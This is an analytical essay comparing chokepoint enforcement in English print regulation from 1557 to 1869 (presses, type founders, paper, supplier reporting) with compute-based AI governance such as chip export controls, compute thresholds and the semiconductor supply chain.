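# Chokepoint enforcement in early modern print control and in compute-based AI governance

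## Controlling a technology through what it needs

In 1662 the English Parliament passed the Licensing Act, as it is usually known, to regulate printing. In the preamble, Parliament complained that "evil disposed persons" were printing seditious and heretical books, and declared that there was "no surer meanes" of preventing this than "reducing and limiting the number of Printing Presses" (*An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, British History Online transcript). Some governments and researchers now reason similarly about artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised processors, which few companies can make, so a government that controls who receives the processors can influence who builds the systems.

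Both policies are examples of chokepoint enforcement. A chokepoint is an input or step that an activity cannot do without and that few people control, so a government can enforce rules there. An input is not a chokepoint if anyone can make it, because inspectors would have to visit everyone, or if it has a good substitute, because people will switch to that. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites examples from outside printing and AI, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers chemical weapons and their precursors, and restrictions on the sale of nuclear material.

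### Input control and content licensing

The 1662 Act combined rules on what people printed with input control, meaning rules on the means of production. Parliament capped the number of master printers (who could own presses and run a printing house) and type founders (who cast the metal letters). It also required carpenters, smiths and founders to notify the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and binders, before making printing equipment for anyone.

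Content licensing requires an official to approve a text before anyone prints it. Under the Act, a printer had to enter each book in the Company's register and obtain a licence from the Lord Chancellor or senior judges for law books, a secretary of state for history and affairs of state, the Earl Marshal for heraldry, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London for nearly everything else. The licenser certified that the text held nothing contrary to the Christian faith, the government or good manners. He kept a copy so the printer could not alter the text afterwards, and the licence appeared at the front of the book.

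Content licensing requires someone to read and judge every text, and it reaches only those printers who submit their texts. Input control requires no reading, because an official can count presses without judging what they print. It is also blunt, since the same press can print psalters or libels. Parliament combined the two methods by requiring each master printer, before he could use a press, to pledge £300 that he would print nothing unlicensed. Limits on English presses did not affect books printed abroad, so Parliament also banned the import of English-language books, with narrow exceptions. Importers had to land other books at London, where a scholar chosen by the bishops and a member of the Company inspected the bales.

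A government can also punish people after they publish. Charles II already had that power, under the Treason Act of 1661 among other laws. The legal historian Ronan Deazley argues in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) that the Licensing Act grew out of a wish to control works before publication, which those laws did not provide for.

AI policy uses similar methods. Export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it, are a form of input control. In October 2022, the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. Approval of a finished model before release is closer to content licensing. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed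 it back once Anthropic promised more safeguards.

A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, combines the two. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Officials used the amount of computation, an input, to decide which products to examine more closely.

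Most regulation of products deals with how people sell and use them rather than with what goes into making them. Sastry and colleagues expect any regime for AI to include rules on its use, but doubt that such rules would be enough against the most severe risks. Anybody who obtains a copy of a trained model can run it on relatively little hardware, so a regulator would miss many uses. Some harmful outputs, such as the design for a pathogen, can also spread far from the computer that produced them. Ministers in 1662 faced a comparable problem with pamphlets, which were much harder to collect after distribution than to stop at the printing house.

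### The printing house and the training run

Work in a hand-press printing house began at the case, a shallow tray with a compartment for each letter. A compositor picked out pieces of metal type one at a time and built them into lines and then pages. He locked the pages into an iron frame and laid the frame on the flat bed of the press. One pressman dabbed ink on the type. Another placed a damp sheet of paper over it, slid the bed under a heavy plate and pulled a bar, which turned a screw and drove the plate down. The two men did this for every sheet, and again for the reverse side. When they had printed enough copies, the workers cleaned the type and put it back in the case for the next job. Setting the type was slow but happened only once for each edition, while every copy had to pass through a press.

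Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them. Sastry and colleagues list three technical inputs to such a model: data, algorithms and compute (the computing power used to train or run it). Skilled people bring the three together.

During training, the network receives examples, often text from the internet, and makes predictions about them. The chips calculate the error in those predictions and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this an enormous number of times. Engineers count the work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers. For a large model, they link thousands of AI chips, processors built for these calculations, into a cluster that works on one task. Further training then makes the model more useful. In early 2024,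 this stage typically took much less compute than the main run.

By the estimates Sastry and colleagues cite, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, while the computation a given sum of money buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. Developers achieved the rest with larger clusters and budgets.

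Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes an input, such as a question, and predicts an output, such as the next word of an answer. In 2024, a single copy of a large model needed perhaps a few dozen chips, but a service with many users needs thousands. Inference already took up most AI compute then, and Amazon's cloud division put it at 90 per cent of its workload.

Training a model is a little like setting type, in that the developer pays for it once and then uses the result many times. But set type was heavy and produced copies only on a press, whereas a trained model is a file that its holder can duplicate at almost no cost. Controls on chips therefore restrict training and large services most, and restrict one person with one copy much less.

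### English print law, 1557 to 1695

A royal charter of 1557 gave the members of the Stationers' Company a monopoly on printing, as Stephen Sedley recounts on Inforrm, a blog about media law. Official licensing of texts also existed by then or soon afterwards, but was working badly by the 1580s. According to Deazley's (2008) *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*, printers entered only 30 works in the Company's register in 1585–86, against a yearly average of 147 between 1576 and 1640, and only 13 per cent of the works entered in 1585 carried a note of an official licenser's approval. These figures suggest that printers made little use of the licensing procedure. They do not show how many of the books that didn't go through it the government would have wanted to stop.

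In May 1586 the printers who held royal monopolies on the most profitable books petitioned the Privy Council, the monarch's governing council, to keep them. They argued that if every man could print, heresies and treasons would spread, "whereas if onlie knowne men doo prynte this inconvenience is avoided". This early argument for a chokepoint came from people who stood to profit from one. Seven weeks later the Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges, issued a decree that required printers to register their presses, barred new presses until the number had fallen, and made the archbishop and the Bishop of London responsible for vetting texts. John Feather attributes the decree to unrest in the book trade alone, while Deazley thinks Elizabeth I's concern about religious controversy also mattered.

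The Star Chamber issued another decree in 1637, with penalties that Deazley calls draconian. Parliament abolished the court in 1641, during the quarrel with Charles I that led to civil war, and then regulated printing through ordinances. Those ordinances had never received royal assent, so they were considered void once the monarchy returned in 1660. Charles II, who wanted a replacement, told the House of Commons through his secretary of state that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a great cause of the recent rebellion. The Licensing Act received royal assent nine days later.

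The Act restored the substance of the 1637 decree, now on Parliament's authority. Parliament enacted it for only two years, renewed it in 1664 and 1665, let it lapse in 1679, and revived it in 1685. It finally let the Act expire in May 1695, largely because of complaints about the Company's commercial power. Licensing before publication in England ended with the Act. Press limits and licensing had by then been used together, with interruptions, for 109 years.

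### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute matters a great deal to the most capable models and, separately, that governments could control it in practice. They base the second claim on compute being detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and on its concentrated supply chain.

Compute is detectable because large clusters need a lot of power and space. A 20,000-chip cluster announced by Amazon would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. But an owner might conceal a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds one still does not know what its chips are computing.

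Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same computing power at the same time. By contrast, anyone with a copy of published data or a published algorithm can make another. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

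Compute is quantifiable because a regulator can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. Nobody can measure a research team's talent this way, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a government may track people.

Market shares indicate that the supply of advanced chips is concentrated in a few firms. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, held about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. To print circuit patterns onto silicon, it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML made. Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres. These figures cover 2020 to 2023, and Sastry and colleagues warn that such facts could change.

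They rate compute high on all four properties, and do not rate data, algorithms or talent high on any of them. They also say that concentration strengthens the other three, so a wider spread of manufacturers would probably make chips harder to find and to withhold. None of the four properties measures how much people need the technology. A machine could be conspicuous, easy to lock up, easy to count and made by one firm, and still give a regulator no leverage if people could manage without it.

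The four tests in the list, along with the question of necessity, apply to presses and type as well as to chips. An official in 1662 could have asked whether he was able to find presses, keep them out of the wrong hands, count them and trace them to a few makers.

### Lessons drawn from the press

A few writers have drawn lessons for AI from the regulation of printing. *Understanding technology regulation through history* (Cinar, 2025) examines English legal responses to the press from the late fifteenth century to the early eighteenth. Cinar found that support for the technology gave way to growing constraint, that competing interest groups and economic power shaped the rules, and that correction came only after disruptive side effects. He concludes that people needed both economic power and a direct stake in the technology to influence regulation, and that involving diverse groups was essential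 to limiting the complications.

The quarrels before 1586 fit the point about economic power. John Wolfe, who led the printers without monopolies, had a direct stake but little wealth, and went to prison in 1582 for challenging the queen's right to grant privileges. He gave up the challenge in return for membership of the Company and a share in one of the monopolies. Cinar extends his argument to AI in McGill University's notice about the study, *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI regulation* (2025). He argues that technology giants now influence how governments treat AI, and that a broad range of participants would help to prevent monopoly. His conclusions about who shapes the rules do not settle whether limits on presses reduced forbidden printing.

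Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is more hostile to regulation. He treats the press as an early case of a recurring pattern in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. He argues that the resulting laws protect established firms and suppress experiment. He thinks general rules on fraud, injury and contract can usually deal with AI too.

There seems to be no full comparison of press limits with compute controls. Writers on AI governance more often use nuclear technology as the comparison. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the similarities between compute and uranium, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that draws on, among other things, the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. An Astral Codex Ten essay uses controlled medicines instead. It defends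 Plan A, a proposal for chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with governments and accept inspection, and argues that chip factories would be easier to regulate than makers of the sedative Xanax because they are fewer and belong to bigger companies.

Printing resembles AI more than uranium or Xanax does in that its products can be copied. Another printer could use a pamphlet printed without a licence as the text for a new edition, much as one leaked model can become many, while a stolen kilogram of uranium remains one kilogram.

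## Which inputs can serve as chokepoints

A printer needed a press, type, ink, paper and people who knew how to use them, and an AI developer needs chips, electricity, data, algorithms and researchers. All of these inputs are necessary, so to identify which can serve as chokepoints, a government has to consider how each one is supplied and who else buys it. A limit on something that everybody uses falls mostly on people who have nothing to do with printing or AI.

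Anyone who wanted a thousand copies of a forbidden text within a few days needed a press, because a scribe produced one copy at a time. An author could still spread a forbidden text without a press. Barnard notes in *The Cambridge History of the Book in Britain Volume 4* that people went on circulating manuscripts after printing arrived, some of them secretly.

### Presses

The hand press was a heavy wooden frame with some iron parts. A joiner or carpenter could build the frame, and a smith could forge the ironwork. These craftsmen worked all over England and made most of their living from other jobs, so officials had no small group of press-makers to watch.

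The career of Roger Ward, a London printer who pirated other men's books, suggests how easily a printer could replace a press. In October 1586 the wardens of the Stationers' Company seized three presses from him and ordered them destroyed. They found and destroyed another in 1590, and about six months later they found one more at Hammersmith. Ward may have had spares hidden all along, but either way, losing four presses in four years had not put him out of business.

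London also had more presses than it needed. In May 1583 the city's 23 printers had 53 presses. Christopher Barker, the Queen's Printer, had reported a few months earlier that eight or ten printing houses would be enough for all England and Scotland. Barker held a valuable royal privilege and disliked competition, but Barnard also finds excess printing capacity in London throughout the period from 1557 to 1695. Printers with idle presses had a reason to accept illegal work.

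By the eighteenth century a rich man could keep a press as a hobby. The writer Horace Walpole set one up beside his villa at Twickenham in 1757, according to the Victoria County History's *Industries* (1911). He seems to have had more trouble with staff than with equipment. In 1760 he complained of "a succession of bad printers", and the press was idle from 1764 to 1768.

### Type

Type was much harder to make. A craftsman cut each letter in relief on the end of a steel rod, called a punch. He hardened the punch and struck it into a piece of copper, leaving a hollow letter called a matrix. A founder then fitted the matrix into a hand-held mould, poured in molten metal, mostly lead, and shook the mould so that the metal ran into the letter. He opened the mould, took out one piece of type and began again. Joseph Moxon, who published a manual of the trade in 1683, estimated that a workman could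 cast 4,000 letters a day.

The slow and expensive part of making type came before the casting. Arthur Nicholls, one of the four founders whom the Star Chamber authorised in 1637, told Archbishop Laud in a petition that he had spent nine months cutting the punches and matrices for one set of about 200 characters, six weeks casting the type and two months on trials. The printers paid him only after that, and they paid what they liked. He received £80 for 400 Greek punches and matrices that he thought were worth £150. In 1572 a new italic was going to cost the printer John Day 40 marks (£26 13s. 4d.). Barker reported in 1582 that type and other equipment had been so expensive in Edward VI's reign that most printers had to agree low prices with booksellers in advance, and often lost money.

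At first many English printers cast their own type, which would have left officials with as many founders to watch as printers. *The Star Chamber Founders, and the London Polyglot* (2011) dates the shift to specialist founders between 1586 and 1637, because the decree of 1586 does not mention type founding and the decree of 1637 does. This evidence is weak, since the judges of 1586 may have overlooked the trade. But the Stationers' Company was dealing with a specialist founder, Benjamin Sympson, by 1597, and with several by 1622. By the 1630s only a few founders supplied new English type.

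Type was not scarce, even though it had few suppliers. Nicholls told Laud that he had "greate store of letters ready cast" which the printers would not take at any price, and that he had earned no more than £48 in four years. He was also asking for permission to become a printer, so he had a motive to sound poor. Still, there is good reason to think demand was weak. Matrices hardly wore out, because the metal cast in them was soft and founders worked by hand. A large roman type that Day had used in 1574 was still in use after 1660, when the editor of the London Polyglot, a Bible in nine languages, used it to print a dedication to Charles II.

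Printers also sold and lent type to one another. In 1582 the Star Chamber questioned Ward about a pirated schoolbook. He admitted borrowing the type from another printer's servant, without the master's knowledge, and said he had since cast new type of his own. A strict limit on new type would have taken many years to affect printers like him, because so much old type was already in circulation.

Imported type was a further difficulty. In the early sixteenth century English printers bought type from Normandy, especially Rouen. According to *English Types*, a chapter on the years 1500 to 1800, the best early types in England were imported because the country lacked native talent for designing and cutting letters. Later the best type came from Holland, and between 1700 and 1720 England probably had more Dutch type than English. The London printer Jacob Tonson is said to have stayed in Amsterdam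 while a founder there cast £300 worth of type for him.

English printers preferred Dutch type, but they could manage without it. An early eighteenth-century inventory of John Baskett's printing house at Oxford lists five presses, seven sizes of type cast by an English founder named Andrews, and three sizes cast in Holland. If the Dutch had stopped selling type, Baskett would have kept printing, though his books would have looked worse.

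The Dutch founders did try to keep control of their matrices, which were more valuable than type because a buyer could use them to cast type indefinitely. In 1710 Thomas James, who wanted to open a foundry in London, went to Amsterdam to buy some. Two founders, Athias and Voskens, refused to sell him any. A third, Cupi, also refused, but offered to cast him as much type as he wanted, as cheaply as anybody. The fourth, Rolij, sold him about 3,500 matrices and 15 moulds, but kept the punches so that he could strike replacements. When Cupi heard that Rolij was selling, he offered his own matrices too, provided that James bought the whole collection.

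James believed that Cupi and Rolij were the only men in the country who cut letters, which would have made the trade highly concentrated. It still failed as a chokepoint because the typefounders were each protecting their own profits, and no guild or government in James's account could make Rolij refuse to sell.

### Paper

Paper looks like a better candidate. English printers imported much of their paper, and foreign merchants long dominated the London trade in it. Paper was also a large part of the cost of a book. The ledgers of Henry Woodfall, a London printer, allow a rough estimate of its share. According to the Victoria County History, Woodfall charged the bookseller Bernard Lintot £30 9s. in December 1735 for printing a volume of Alexander Pope's works. Lintot ordered 3,000 ordinary copies and 75 fine ones, each using 14½ sheets of paper. Woodfall also charged £2 16s. 3d. for 2¼ reams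 of paper, about enough for the fine copies alone, so Lintot presumably supplied the rest himself.

At 500 sheets to the ream, the ordinary copies needed 87 reams. Lintot very likely spent more on paper than on printing, as he would have if those reams cost more than seven shillings each. The fine paper cost 25 shillings a ream, and in 1653 the editor of the London Polyglot was choosing between paper at 11 shillings and paper at 15, though for a much grander book.

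In 1637 the Star Chamber ordered suppliers of presses, ironwork and type to report their customers, but it left out paper suppliers. The most likely reason is that too many people sold and used paper. Barnard thinks merchants probably made more profit from importing paper for writing, wrapping and printing than the whole book trade made from printed texts. Rationing paper would have affected lawyers, merchants and grocers, and officials would have had to track each ream from the wholesaler to its final buyer.

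The amounts of paper were also too small to notice. A thousand copies of a one-sheet pamphlet took two reams, and Ward's pirated schoolbook took about twenty. Any printing house with lawful work had that much paper on hand, so an official who counted reams could not have told a seditious printer from an honest one.

Governments could still use paper to make printing more or less expensive. In the 1650s Oliver Cromwell lifted the tax on paper imported for the London Polyglot, as a favour to its editor. Parliament raised costs for the whole trade with the Stamp Act of 1712. From August of that year, the duty on each copy of a newspaper or pamphlet was a halfpenny for half a sheet and a penny for a full sheet. Publishers had to print newspapers on paper that already carried the revenue stamp. Parliament also taxed paper itself, both imported and English. Officials could collect these taxes at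 the port, the mill and the stamp office without knowing what anyone meant to print.

Licensing had ended seventeen years before, and the duties gave the government a new hold on the cheap press. The need to raise money for the long war with France was reason enough for the duties, whatever ministers thought of newspapers. Publishers soon found a gap in the law. The duty on a pamphlet of more than one sheet was two shillings a sheet, however many copies were printed. Some therefore expanded their weekly papers to a sheet and a half and paid three shillings an edition. They would have paid more than £4 on a thousand copies of a single-sheet paper. Parliament closed the gap in 1725.

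A tax of this kind works on publishers who need to make a profit and sell openly. Someone who wanted to circulate one seditious sheet could pay the penny, or print without a stamp and commit another offence besides sedition.

### Skilled labour

Compositors and pressmen were necessary but not scarce. The Victoria County History gives a figure of 140 working printers in and around London in 1666, and if Barker was right about the number of printing houses, many of them were short of lawful work. Governments nevertheless limited apprentices and journeymen.

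People who could cut good punches were rare. When a fire destroyed the Anglo-Saxon type intended for a grammar by the scholar Elizabeth Elstob, the judge Lord Parker paid for a new set. Humphrey Wanley, an expert on old manuscripts, drew the letters, but the founder Robert Andrews cut them so badly that Wanley called him a "blunderer". Those who had the skill guarded it. The first two William Caslons, father and son, who ran the leading English foundry of the eighteenth century, cut their punches behind closed doors and kept even their apprentices out.

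Type came closest to a chokepoint among the printer's inputs because it was necessary, difficult to make and controlled by few people. But printers could also use old type or get it from abroad, and outsiders proved able to learn how to make it.

### The AI chip supply chain

An AI chip passes through several companies before a developer can use it, and a government can ask the same questions at each stage.

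Chip manufacturers build circuits in layers on a silicon disc. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and the factory then etches or fills the pattern. Shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Sastry and colleagues say these machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. They also report an argument that manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. If so, the machines are a stronger chokepoint for making such chips cheaply and in quantity than for making them at all.

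In 2020, TSMC dominated contract manufacturing, which means making chips for outside customers, in the 10-nanometre class and below. (The figure in nanometres names a generation of technology and no longer measures any part of the chip.) Samsung had the rest of that market, which excludes companies that make chips for themselves. A rule on the most advanced contract manufacturing therefore needed the agreement of two governments, Taiwan's and South Korea's.

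An AI processor also needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States have supplied nearly all of this memory. The United States restricted sales of it to China in December 2024. Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, used to be routine. For AI chips it has become difficult enough to hold up production, and TSMC has done much of it. Memory and packaging matter because a country could learn to make good processors and still be unable to finish an AI chip.

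Chip design is also concentrated, but Nvidia's market share covers only graphics processors and leaves out other AI chips, such as those Google designs for itself. A design is also information, which a rival can imitate or a thief can copy. But designers can't produce advanced chips without access to an advanced factory, so controls on fabrication restrict them too.

Cloud providers, at the end of the chain, own data centres and rent out computing power. A few large companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate this market. A rule on cloud services has an advantage over a rule on chip sales because the customer never takes possession of the chips. A provider can cut off a customer within hours, whereas a manufacturer cannot easily recover a chip it has sold.

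Sastry and colleagues describe the whole supply chain as inelastic, because new companies find it very hard to enter and existing ones cannot increase supply quickly. The market shares they report are too old to show who leads each step in 2026. Still, the chain's structure is unlike that of early modern type founding, where one skilled man with a furnace, a mould and some steel could do every step.

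In this chain, chips resemble type and lithography machines resemble matrices, because a buyer of the machines can go on producing chips for years. The Dutch founders of 1710 were happy to sell type but reluctant to sell matrices. Modern governments have restricted both chips and lithography machines. ASML does not face the problem that Cupi had with Rolij, because it is a single company under a single government that can forbid a sale.

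Electricity is the AI input most like paper in early modern printing. Every cluster needs it, but so does everyone else, and it has many suppliers. A seditious pamphlet used only two reams from a trade that handled a vast number, but a large cluster draws enough power in one place for the local electricity company to notice.

Ordinary chips also resemble paper. Sastry and colleagues expect much AI to run on processors in phones and similar devices, and do not think any single actor could control most of them. They recommend excluding small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI from the rules. The Star Chamber seems to have made a similar choice when it listed type but not paper.

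### Data, algorithms and researchers

Data and algorithms are as necessary to AI as chips are, and progress can come from them alone. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, improved on earlier designs while using about as much data and computing power.

Researchers also published the method, so everyone has it. Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms low on both detectability and excludability. Companies have become more secretive, and OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4 in 2023 than about GPT-2 in 2019. But this secrecy does little to help a regulator, who still cannot see what a company's chips are computing. A ban on using a published method would bind law-abiding domestic developers, but developers who were abroad or willing to break the law would continue to use it.

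Data rates slightly better on excludability, because an owner can keep a collection private, but it rates poorly on concentration. Developers take much of their training text from the public internet, pay people to label examples, and increasingly produce data with less human involvement. Labelling alone was worth an estimated $5 billion in 2023, and much of the work went to countries with lower wages. A regulator who tried to control this trade would soon face the same problem as with paper, since there are many suppliers and no way to tell from a purchase what the buyer intends.

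Researchers are scarcer, more like punch-cutters than pressmen. Governments influence their numbers through visas and education. Researchers have also used their scarcity themselves, as when Google withdrew from Project Maven, an American military contract, after its employees protested. The people who controlled a scarce input decided what it would be used for, and no government could have relied on them to choose the use it wanted.

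### Chinese chips and English type

Export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to replace their foreign suppliers, and Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of governing compute. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre-class processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC made the processor without EUV machines, using older lithography machines to expose the same layer several times. This method takes longer and spoils more chips, but it worked, at least for a phone.

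People with a stake in export controls have disagreed about how far China trails the United States in AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, defending the American export controls he administered, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he warned against a false sense of security. A few weeks earlier Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had said that China was very close behind the United States, a claim that helped Nvidia's case for selling chips in China. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said that the company's individual chips were a generation behind American ones, and that it made up for this by linking many together.

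Ren's statement is the most informative of the three, since he had little reason to play down his own product. It suggests that China could get computing power from worse chips if it had enough of them, which makes the number of chips matter more than their quality. But all three men spoke in the spring and early summer of 2025, so their figures cannot show how much Chinese production had grown by late 2026, and a limit of 200,000 may no longer have held.

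England took about ten years to end its dependence on Dutch type. The elder William Caslon was an engraver of gun-locks and barrels who also made tools for bookbinders. Some London printers noticed how neat his lettering was. One of them, William Bowyer, took him to James's foundry, where he saw part of the type-founding business for the first time. Caslon asked for a day to think, then said he was sure he could cut type. Bowyer and two other printers together lent him £500.

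Caslon's first work, a set of Arabic type for a missionary society, probably dates from 1720. The Victoria County History gives 1740, which must be too late because the society published its Arabic New Testament in 1727. By about 1730 Caslon was supplying the King's printers. The same history credits him with driving Dutch type out of the English market, and King's College London describes his types as among the most heavily used in England by mid-century.

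Caslon was not unique. Alexander Wilson, a surgeon's assistant from St Andrews, visited a London foundry with a friend in the late 1730s and decided to take up the trade. After failing to invent a better process, he and his partner, Baine, taught themselves the ordinary one, reportedly without asking any London workman for help. They opened a foundry at St Andrews in 1742.

These men succeeded because the craft was small enough for one or two people to master. Caslon moved into it from a neighbouring trade, with borrowed money and a few tools. A Chinese manufacturer that wants to match TSMC must find or develop lithography machines, memory and packaging, in addition to having its own factory. That should take far more money and many more people than Caslon needed. It need not take more time, because Chinese chipmakers are backed by a large state, while Caslon was backed by only three printers.

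Type founding in England remained concentrated as it grew, but the suppliers were now English. The law had stopped limiting founders by 1695, yet through the eighteenth century England rarely had more than four important foundries, the number the Star Chamber had allowed in 1637. A Chinese chip industry could also end up with a handful of companies making nearly everything, which would give Beijing a chokepoint of its own even as Washington lost one.

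## Suppliers who must report or refuse

When an input has few suppliers, a government can make them help enforce its rules. It can order them to report each sale, so that officials know who has the equipment, or to refuse each sale until an official approves it. Reporting is useful only if officials can act against the buyer afterwards. Refusing a sale works even when officials can't reach the buyer, but the seller loses business and some harmless buyers go without equipment.

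English governments relied mostly on reports from suppliers to control printing, while the United States controls AI chips mostly by making suppliers refuse sales, largely because the buyers it worries about are abroad.

### Notice to the Stationers' Company

The Stationers' Company was collecting reports from founders forty years before the Star Chamber made such reports compulsory for the whole trade. In 1597 it made the founder Benjamin Sympson sign a bond under which he would forfeit £40 if he cast or delivered any type without telling the Company's master and wardens, in writing, whom it was for. In 1622 the Company took similar bonds from the founders as a group.

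In his 1887 history of English type founding, Talbot Baines Reed suggests that raids by the Stationers' Company probably helped create a separate type-founding trade. After the decree of 1586, the Company's wardens could seize a printer's type and melt it. They may also have taken punches, matrices and moulds, which were much harder to replace. A printer who expected a raid therefore had a reason to buy type from somebody else and keep no casting equipment. If Reed is right, pressure on printers pushed type founding into fewer hands and gave the authorities a reason to watch the founders.

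The Star Chamber extended the duty in 1637. Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637* gives the full decree. Under clause 14, no joiner or carpenter could make a press, no smith could forge ironwork for one and no founder could cast type until he had told the master and wardens who the customer was. Importers and buyers of type had the same duty. Clause 13 required landlords to give notice before letting a house, vault or cellar to a printer. The judges set no fixed penalty for suppliers who failed to report, and left the punishment to the court.

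These duties lapsed when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber. According to Reed, Parliament's ordinance of 1643 did not mention founders, but an Act of 1649 again required notice before anyone cast type or made printing equipment. Section 9 of the 1662 Act repeated clause 14 almost word for word and set the penalty at £5 for each offence. Half went to the king and half to whoever sued, so a foundry's workmen and competitors had a reason to inform on it.

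Arthur Nicholls, a poor founder, would have needed five months to earn £5, by his own account of his income. Section 15 also barred anyone working in or for the trade who broke any part of the Act from practising for three years, and permanently after a second conviction. Deazley rightly says that Parliament relaxed the penalties of 1637, but a founder who hid one sale still risked much more than £5.

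Reed describes the 1662 rule as a ban on casting or importing type without the Company's licence. In the text on British History Online, however, Parliament required only notice. Under section 9, a founder had to name his customer to the wardens, but the section gave them no power to forbid the sale. They could compare the name with the list of men allowed to print and then check what the customer was doing with the type.

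The scheme depended on what the Company did with the names. Roger L'Estrange, who became the government's Surveyor of the Press in 1663, did not trust the Company. He called the stationers the "most Dangerous People of all" in spreading seditious books, and complained that the law expected them "to Prosecute their own Agents, and to Punish Themselves" (quoted in Deazley). L'Estrange wanted the job of controlling the press, and his pamphlet helped him get it. But he was right about the conflict of interest, because founders reported to an organisation run by their own customers.

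The government also seems to have had little interest in suppliers once it had caught a printer. John Twyn was sentenced to death in 1664 for printing a treasonable book, and a bookseller and a bookbinder stood trial at the same time. Reed found nothing in the published account about who had cast the type.

### Four founders and a register

Reports are easier to check when few people have to make them. In 1637 the Star Chamber named four type founders, John Grismand, Thomas Wright, Arthur Nicholls and Alexander Fifield, and allowed no others. When one died or lost his place, the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London chose a successor with six other members of the High Commission, the Crown's church court. Each founder could keep two apprentices. He could employ only freemen and apprentices of the trade, apart from one boy to break waste metal off new type.

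Parliament kept the rules on founders in the 1662 Act, although Deazley writes that it abandoned them. Section 10 kept the limit of four founders and again had the archbishop and the bishop choose them. Section 12 limited each founder to one, two or three apprentices, depending on his rank in his company. Section 13 required a founder without a journeyman to take on an unemployed journeyman who came to him, even if he could manage without one. Parliament explained in the Act that unemployed journeymen had done much of the secret printing.

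The Company enforced the founders' duties at least some of the time. In 1668 it proposed Thomas Goring to the archbishop for a vacant founder's place, calling him "an honest and sufficient man". In 1674 it ordered all founders to report how much type they were casting for each customer, and told its clerk to enter the reports in a book "to be provided for that purpose". The wording suggests the Company had no such book until then, twelve years after the Act. In 1685 it withheld a dividend from the founder Godfrey Head until he accounted for the type he was casting. In 1693 it sent founders, press makers and joiners printed reminders of their duty to report.

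A body that gets regular reports does not need to send such reminders. The Company could put pressure on Head because it owed him money, but it had no similar leverage over a country carpenter who built one press in ten years. No register of founders' reports survived for Reed to examine, so he could not say how many sales the founders declared.

The evidence on compliance with the cap is also mixed. Joseph Moxon wrote in 1683 that founders, like printers, had grown "very many", but Reed thought there were never more than four while the Act was in force. Moxon knew the trade at first hand, whereas Reed was writing two centuries later from records that an unauthorised founder would have tried to stay out of. The two accounts would be compatible if Moxon was counting workmen as well as masters, as he may have been. Still, Reed's account alone is not enough to establish full compliance.

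Reed also blamed the restrictions for bad work. He argued that a printer safe from competition had no reason to buy good type, and he called the typography of the whole Stuart period "a disgrace to English art". He credited the end of the Act with the revival that followed. The dates only partly support him. The cap may have made English founders worse, but after it ended in 1695, English printers still relied on Dutch type for about 25 years, until Caslon began cutting his own.

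### The Unlawful Societies Act of 1799

After the Act lapsed, a W. Mascall proposed that every printer, founder and press maker declare on oath how many presses he had and how much his type weighed. Nothing came of the proposal, and founders and press makers worked for about another century without any duty to report.

Parliament returned to the idea during the war with revolutionary France. The Unlawful Societies Act of July 1799 mainly targeted radical political clubs, but it also covered printing equipment. Anyone who kept a press or type for printing had to notify the clerk of the peace, who kept the county's legal records, and obtain a certificate. Type founders, press makers and dealers had to do the same before they traded. The clerk charged a dealer one shilling and sent a copy of the notice to a secretary of state. A dealer also had to keep a written account of everyone who bought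 type or presses from him, and show it to any justice of the peace who asked. Breaking any of these rules carried a £20 penalty.

Dealers had to register but did not need permission to trade. Section 25 "authorized and required" the clerk to issue a dealer's certificate, so he could not turn down a founder whose politics he disliked. Parliament did not revive the limit on numbers either. Instead of reporting before each sale, as they had in 1662, dealers kept a list that a magistrate could consult once he suspected something, which was much less work for everybody. The reports also now went to magistrates and ministers, who did not share the Stationers' commercial interests.

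The register formally lasted exactly seventy years. *The Newspapers, Printers, and Reading Rooms Repeal Act, 1869*, passed on 12 July, repealed the sections on certificates and sales records. According to Hansard, the MP Acton Ayrton had told the House of Commons in April that the laws in the bill dated from "very troubled times" and were no longer needed.

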